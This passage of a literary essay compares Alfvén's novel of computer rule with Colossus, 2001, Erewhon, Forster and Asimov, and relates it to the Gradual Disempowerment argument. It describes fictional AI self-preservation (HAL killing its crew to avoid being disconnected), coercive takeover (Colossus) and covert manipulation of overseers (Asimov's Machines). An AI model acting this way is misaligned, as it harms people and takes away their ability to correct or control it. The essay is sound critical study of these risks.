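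Colossus's goals are harder to determine. It could be the kind of literal-minded machine Wiener feared. It was told to defend a country and finds that the surest way is to control both sides' missiles. But it also demands a successor and expects to be loved, and neither has an obvious connection to air defence. HAL has much narrower aims, to finish its mission and to stay switched on. Alfvén's computers pursue whatever task they have.

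Alfvén's computers have also won people's affection, which Colossus expects but does not yet have. Colossus destroys Los Angeles, while Alfvén's computers win people over without any such attack. Early in the book, some mathematicians feel a friendliness towards one particular machine that the narrator is tempted to call love, and they refuse to work with any other. By the end, people feel "the deepest gratitude" towards computers in general.

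Forbin knows that his opponent is Colossus, and he can argue with it, lie to it and refuse to love it. In 2001, HAL has a voice and a memory room that Bowman can enter. The nearest equivalent in Alfvén's book is the Government Machine, but a rebel who broke into its abandoned shell would find little more than a device for punching tape.

### What happens when the machine stops

In *Colossus*, the people who want to stop the machine never reach it. They can only attack what it uses, first the link to Guardian and then the warheads, and each time it retaliates with missiles. They fail because someone decided before the story began that Colossus should have no off switch. An accessible switch would have changed the plot, because Forbin had misgivings from the start and he and his staff knew the machine well enough to use one.

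HAL can be disconnected, and Bowman saves his own life by doing so. Once he reaches the memory room, HAL can only talk. By then HAL has already killed the other four crew members, partly because it learned that the crew might disconnect it. A machine with a task to finish has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, whether or not it also fears death.

In Clarke's novel, HAL runs everything on Discovery, so a complete shutdown would also kill Bowman. Bowman therefore disconnects only the higher functions, which plan and speak, and leaves the automatic systems that keep the ship going. This works because the designers kept the two sets of functions separate, and because the ship carries its own air, food and fuel.

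Alfvén's engineers try much the same thing when they run a few factories by hand after the worldwide failure, but their system, unlike Discovery's, has no self-contained part to fall back on. Alfvén compares society to an animal whose brain has stopped. Its muscles are sound and its blood still contains oxygen, but the whole body may die unless the nervous system starts again soon.

In the Great Disaster in Alfvén's book, all the computers in the world stop working and none of them can retaliate. Forbin's allies badly want such a shutdown, but in Alfvén's book it kills most of humanity. Some survivors smash computers for spare parts, but they piously preserve most of them, and once they have food and shelter they start learning how to repair them. The shutdown arguably frees only the animals and plants. The lakes clear, grass covers the highways, and the stars become visible without electric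 lights.

So an off switch would not have helped the people in Alfvén's story. They would have needed farms, tools and people who knew how to use them, but they had given all these up long before, because they seemed unnecessary while the computers worked well. Jones's characters lose control through one decision about a machine's design, whereas Alfvén's lose the ability to live without machines through decisions that had nothing to do with safety, such as closing the schools.

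Alfvén's ending arguably rests on force as well. In the last chapter the narrator explains that computers control all production, which "would automatically stop in the event of an attempted revolt". That would cut off food and could kill more people than the missile that destroys Los Angeles. The narrator also mentions the Great Disaster as a reminder of what happens when computers are out of action, which would sound very much like a threat if it came from a computer.

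The objection is right about the last chapter. By then people could not leave the arrangement even if they wanted to. The book doesn't make clear whether the computers would stop production to punish a revolt or because the rebels had damaged them, but people would starve either way. But the threat of starvation can't explain how the computers came to power, because it works only on people who already depend on them for food. Colossus has its missiles from the start and uses them to make governments obey. Alfvén's people obeyed for generations before anyone thought about revolt, and the narrator raises the possibility only to dismiss it as foolish.

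Obedience also protects people less in Alfvén's world. In Colossus, when the leaders restore the link between Colossus and Guardian, the two computers destroy the missiles. In Alfvén's tale, the supercomputers have made no demand that people could meet, and people who have never disobeyed are waiting to learn how many humans the computers will keep.

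## Had such a story been told before, and how have readers taken Alfvén's?

### Evolution towards the machine

Samuel Butler asked what machines would do with people almost a century before Alfvén. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has banned machinery and translates the treatise that led to the ban. "The Book of the Machines" argues that machines are evolving far faster than animals or plants ever did. It concedes that they show little sign of consciousness now, but says the same was once true of life on Earth. It counts machines as able to reproduce even though they need people to do it, because red clover needs the bumblebee in the same way. People drive the machines' evolution, it argues, by keeping and improving the ones that serve them best.

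According to the treatise, nearly everyone would also be dead in six weeks if people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more. The writer expects no battle between people and machines, because the change will be too gradual to offend anyone and most people will accept whatever feeds and clothes them more cheaply. He thinks machines will treat people well as long as people are useful to them.

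Alfvén's symbiotic age has the same slow exchange of services, in which each side improves the other's prospects. Butler's writer relied on the machines' need for people as a safeguard, but Alfvén's supercomputers lose that need once they can reproduce alone. But Butler's machines are steam engines and watches, and he never shows one making a decision for somebody. His Erewhonians also act on the warning. After a civil war they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, which nobody in Alfvén's book considers doing.

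Arthur C. Clarke took up the evolutionary argument in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The book grew out of essays he wrote for *Playboy* in 1961, according to a foreword reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025). Clarke finds it more accurate to say that tools invented man than that man invented tools. Apes that used tools gained from having better hands and brains, so tool use helped turn them into humans. He expects the machines that humans are now building to succeed them, and he considers producing these successors a noble purpose for a species to have served.

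Alfvén's narrator offers mankind the same consolation. He says man's true greatness is that no other creature is intelligent enough to see that "the purpose of evolution was the computer". Clarke means his version seriously, whereas Alfvén gives the idea to a narrator who admits that a strict historian would want less of this sort of argument, and then continues it.

Clarke also anticipated part of the Sociological Complexity Theorem. In a passage quoted in Scrapbox's *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*, he says that machines less intelligent than people might escape human control "by sheer speed of operation". Alfvén's theorem is also based on human slowness, but it makes the larger claim that people were already too slow to run their own society before computers existed. Clarke's chapter is an essay about the fate of a species, with no managers, ministers or collapse.

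### Comfort and management

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is the obvious precedent for the collapse in Alfvén's tale. Forster's people live underground in private rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. They lecture to one another through screens, much as Alfvén's citizens attend meetings by teletotal. A Central Committee announces reforms but does not cause them; it gives in to a pressure that nobody can trace, and people call the result progress. People understand their neighbours' duties less as they learn their own better, and no one alive understands the whole Machine.

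It fails gradually. The recorded music develops a gasping sound, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain, are promised repairs, and get used to the fault. Then one night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Eventually communications stop everywhere at once, followed by the light and the air.

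The Great Disaster is recognisably the same event as the collapse in Forster's story, and people are helpless in it for the same reason. Alfvén gives less warning of it, since his network seems to work well until almost the last day, and he spends more time on the engineering problem of starting again. The main difference is in what people learn. Forster's heroine, Vashti, fears as she dies that some fool will restart the Machine tomorrow. Her son Kuno says this will never happen, because humanity has learnt its lesson. Alfvén's survivors restart the computers as soon as they know how, and conclude that the disaster happened because people had been allowed near them.

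Forster's story begins long after the Machine has taken over, so it does not show how anyone gave up a particular job. The Machine also has no successor and no opinion of the people who depend on it. It controls the death rate and refuses Vashti's requests for euthanasia, but never calculates what humanity costs.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), includes the managers that Forster leaves out. Four giant computers, called the Machines, direct the economies of the Earth's four regions. War, unemployment and famine have ended, and it no longer matters who owns a factory, because any owner would run it as the Machines advise. The official in charge of the East calls his job largely a sinecure. Engineers developed the Machines in about ten steps, using each artificial brain to calculate the design of a more complicated one, and no human can now check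 the results.

The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, worries about small errors: twenty thousand tons of surplus steel, a canal two months late, a bankrupt iodine plant. When he asks a Machine to explain the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* explains that the Machines are easing members of an anti-Machine society out of positions of power, because damage to the Machines would harm humanity. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

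Asimov's story is the closest of the four to the middle of Alfvén's book. It already has the decisions nobody can check, the officials with nothing to do and the end of war, and its Machines rule without any show of force. But Asimov's people still believe they could manage without them. The official in charge of the Tropics calls his Machine a labour-saving device and says the region would make the same progress without it, only more slowly. Alfvén's Great Disaster tests that claim, which Asimov never does.

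The other difference is the First Law of Robotics, which forbids Asimov's robots to harm people or allow them to be harmed. Calvin reasons that the Machines apply it to humanity as a whole, so they may ruin the owner of an iodine plant but could not consider whether humanity is worth maintaining. Alfvén's computers have no such law. The only reasons his narrator can find for them to spare people are their respect for tradition and the chance that people might be useful again.

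### Early readers

Reviewers first noticed the tone. Lundh quotes one, without giving a name or date, who found the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation". The jacket of the British edition described the book as a "witty and sardonic comment upon our world". The two descriptions are compatible, since much of the wit comes from describing the end of mankind in the style of a company's annual report.

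The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl was more enthusiastic. He had written a successful opera about a spaceship, *Aniara*, and he probably read Alfvén's book while recovering from a heart attack in a Stockholm hospital. He wrote to Alfvén that it had "ignited" him, and the Royal Opera commissioned the work for its 1969–70 season. Alfvén doubted that anyone could put the future on a stage, but Blomdahl persuaded him that the result would be abstract enough. Alfvén agreed on condition that he and his daughter write the libretto.

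The two men held a press conference in KTH's plasma physics department in September 1967. They had no music to present, so they talked about how computers would relieve people of chores and, in the end, of thinking. Blomdahl said he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer". He planned an opera without arias, in which noises from the history of technology would gradually drown out the orchestra, and tape recorders partly controlled by cosmic radiation would make each performance different. Recorded heartbeats of cardiac patients, including his own, would represent the diseases of civilisation. In 1968 he rang Alfvén to say he was ready to start composing, and had a fatal heart attack that evening.

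Elsewhere people used the book to argue about policy. A German translation came out in 1970, and in 1973 the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used it to open a public discussion of the future role of computers. Brunnstein later influenced German law on data protection and computer security, but that does not show that the novel did. In Sweden, Fredrikzon writes, it stirred debate among politicians and intellectuals until the early 1970s, when attention moved to data and privacy. This shift may help explain why the book faded. People who worry about who can see a citizen's records are assuming that the authorities control the computers, and in Alfvén's book the authorities do not.

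### Utopia, dystopia or existential risk

Lundh (2011) thinks Alfvén takes no clear position for or against technology. She calls the book neither utopian nor dystopian, or both at once, because it treats computers as a natural product of evolution and also exposes human failings. Her reading fits the narrator's account of the past, in which life becomes easier and war ends. It is harder to defend for the last chapter, unless the reader is as untroubled as Blomdahl by the prospect of being replaced.

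Fredrikzon has no such doubts, and his Manifund proposal of October 2024 calls the book the first he knows of to tell a story of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or future) in which superintelligent machines endanger people through a breakdown of governance. He stresses that the machines are not evil. People willingly hand over control because machines are efficient and convenient, society becomes too complex to oversee, and in the end humans are "simply no longer needed for anything". This sets the book apart from stories of robot revolt such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Fredrikzon hopes that a short, funny novel will reach people who would never read a policy paper.

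Fredrikzon's summary fits most of the book well, but it treats two dangers as one. He locates the existential danger in "systemic collapse in machineries of bureaucracy". That collapse is the Great Disaster, which leaves the survivors free of computers for a time. The threat to the species comes at the end, when the administration is working better than ever. He also credits the book with being among the first to imagine "a singular machine intelligence" running all of society. But Alfvén has many supercomputers, and Forster had already put a whole civilisation inside one Machine in 1909, though not an intelligent one. Fredrikzon himself names Butler as a forerunner on machine reproduction.

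He asked for $20,000 towards a new English edition, which would be the first in more than half a century. Stanford University Press was interested, according to a later note on the proposal, but the edition does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In Swedish, the book was reissued in the 1980s and again in 2016, with illustrations. An opera by Carl and Åsa Unander-Scharin opened in 2022 in a disused reactor hall 25 metres under KTH and returns there on 17 September 2027, according to KTH's *The Tale*.

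### What Alfvén meant by it

Neither Lundh nor Fredrikzon quotes Alfvén on whether he meant the book as a warning or a satire. Alfvén wrote an afterword for a later Swedish edition, probably the one from the 1980s, but Alexandra Andersson's *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage* mentions only his recollection of the planned opera. At the 1967 press conference he and Blomdahl sounded much like the narrator, who is pleased that computers relieved mankind of "the burden of thought itself". Alfvén may have been keeping up the joke or making a sincere forecast.

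The text is better evidence, and much of it makes fun of the 1960s. Future historians cannot explain why anyone built big cities. One theory is that people were too stupid to see that every measure made matters worse, another is that they were imitating termites, and a third is that all civilisations have an urge to pile up stone. Motorists in traffic jams may have been worshipping the steering wheel. When organisers recreate a jam for tourists, the noise and fumes cause a panic, and nobody repeats the experiment. The "nullity school" is a joke about Sweden, which had recently introduced a "unity school" and then a "basic school".

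Other passages are too close to Alfvén's own opinions to be only jokes. He campaigned for disarmament and criticised Swedish energy policy. His narrator remarks that by the dawn of the computer age only gangsters, politicians and soldiers still killed people, and that they did it far more effectively than Stone Age man. Alfvén very likely agreed. So a reader cannot work out his view simply by reversing whatever the narrator says. He probably meant the complaint that governments were leading the world towards nuclear war, but not the conclusion that computers should therefore replace them.

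The book is most likely both a satire and a warning. The satire makes the warning harder to act on, because Alfvén mocks the people who would have to take back control as thoroughly as he mocks the society that does without them. He may have thought jokes were the best way to make a serious point. His narrator says that experts refused to take Parkinson's Law seriously partly because Parkinson presented it "wittily and intelligently", which "always riles people".

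### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a similar case, without the humour, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power. The economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, think and fight. A government that depends on workers' taxes and soldiers' obedience has to keep many of its citizens reasonably content. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, these systems need people less.

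Competition makes this hard to stop, because a firm or country that keeps slower, more expensive humans in its decisions risks losing to one that doesn't. Loss of human control in one area also spreads to others. Companies that depend on AI can press for laws that suit them, and a culture produced largely by AI may teach people to accept the result. Votes and property rights might remain in law but lose their effect.

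A common objection is that this underrates what well-behaved AI could do for people. If engineers learn to build systems that reliably do what their users want, people could ask those systems where events are heading and get their help in agreeing on limits. Humans would still own the companies and could still tax them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it is not enough for each system to follow its designers' intentions, because competition can push everybody in a direction that nobody chose. The objection still has some force, because disempowerment would require people to keep failing to use good advice. But it assumes that people would ask for the advice and act on it, whereas Alfvén's citizens, who have excellent advisers and a vote on everything, attach a device to the teletotal that votes for them.

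Alfvén's first computer society matches the argument closely in other ways. Each area sets an example for the next, and the case for replacing the government is that industry became more productive as managers lost power. Computers also come to write poetry, music and history that are hard to tell from people's work. Competition matters less in the book than in the argument. Sellers have to get computers because buyers have them, but rivalry between states disappears early. Managers hand over their work because it is a burden, while people who want a better-organised society take work away from clerks, teachers and doctors.

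The larger departure concerns work. Computers in that first society still need programmers and maintenance men, so by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning people should have kept some power. They do, because the bureaucrats in charge of maintenance can block its automation. People lose this power only when the survivors of the Great Disaster exclude them from every vital function. The survivors take this decisive step for safety, and competition plays no part in it.

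Alfvén's people also stay rich long after they have lost all influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people would stop providing for them, perhaps even for their basic needs. In Alfvén's book, the factories keep supplying luxuries as they always have, until someone works out the cost.
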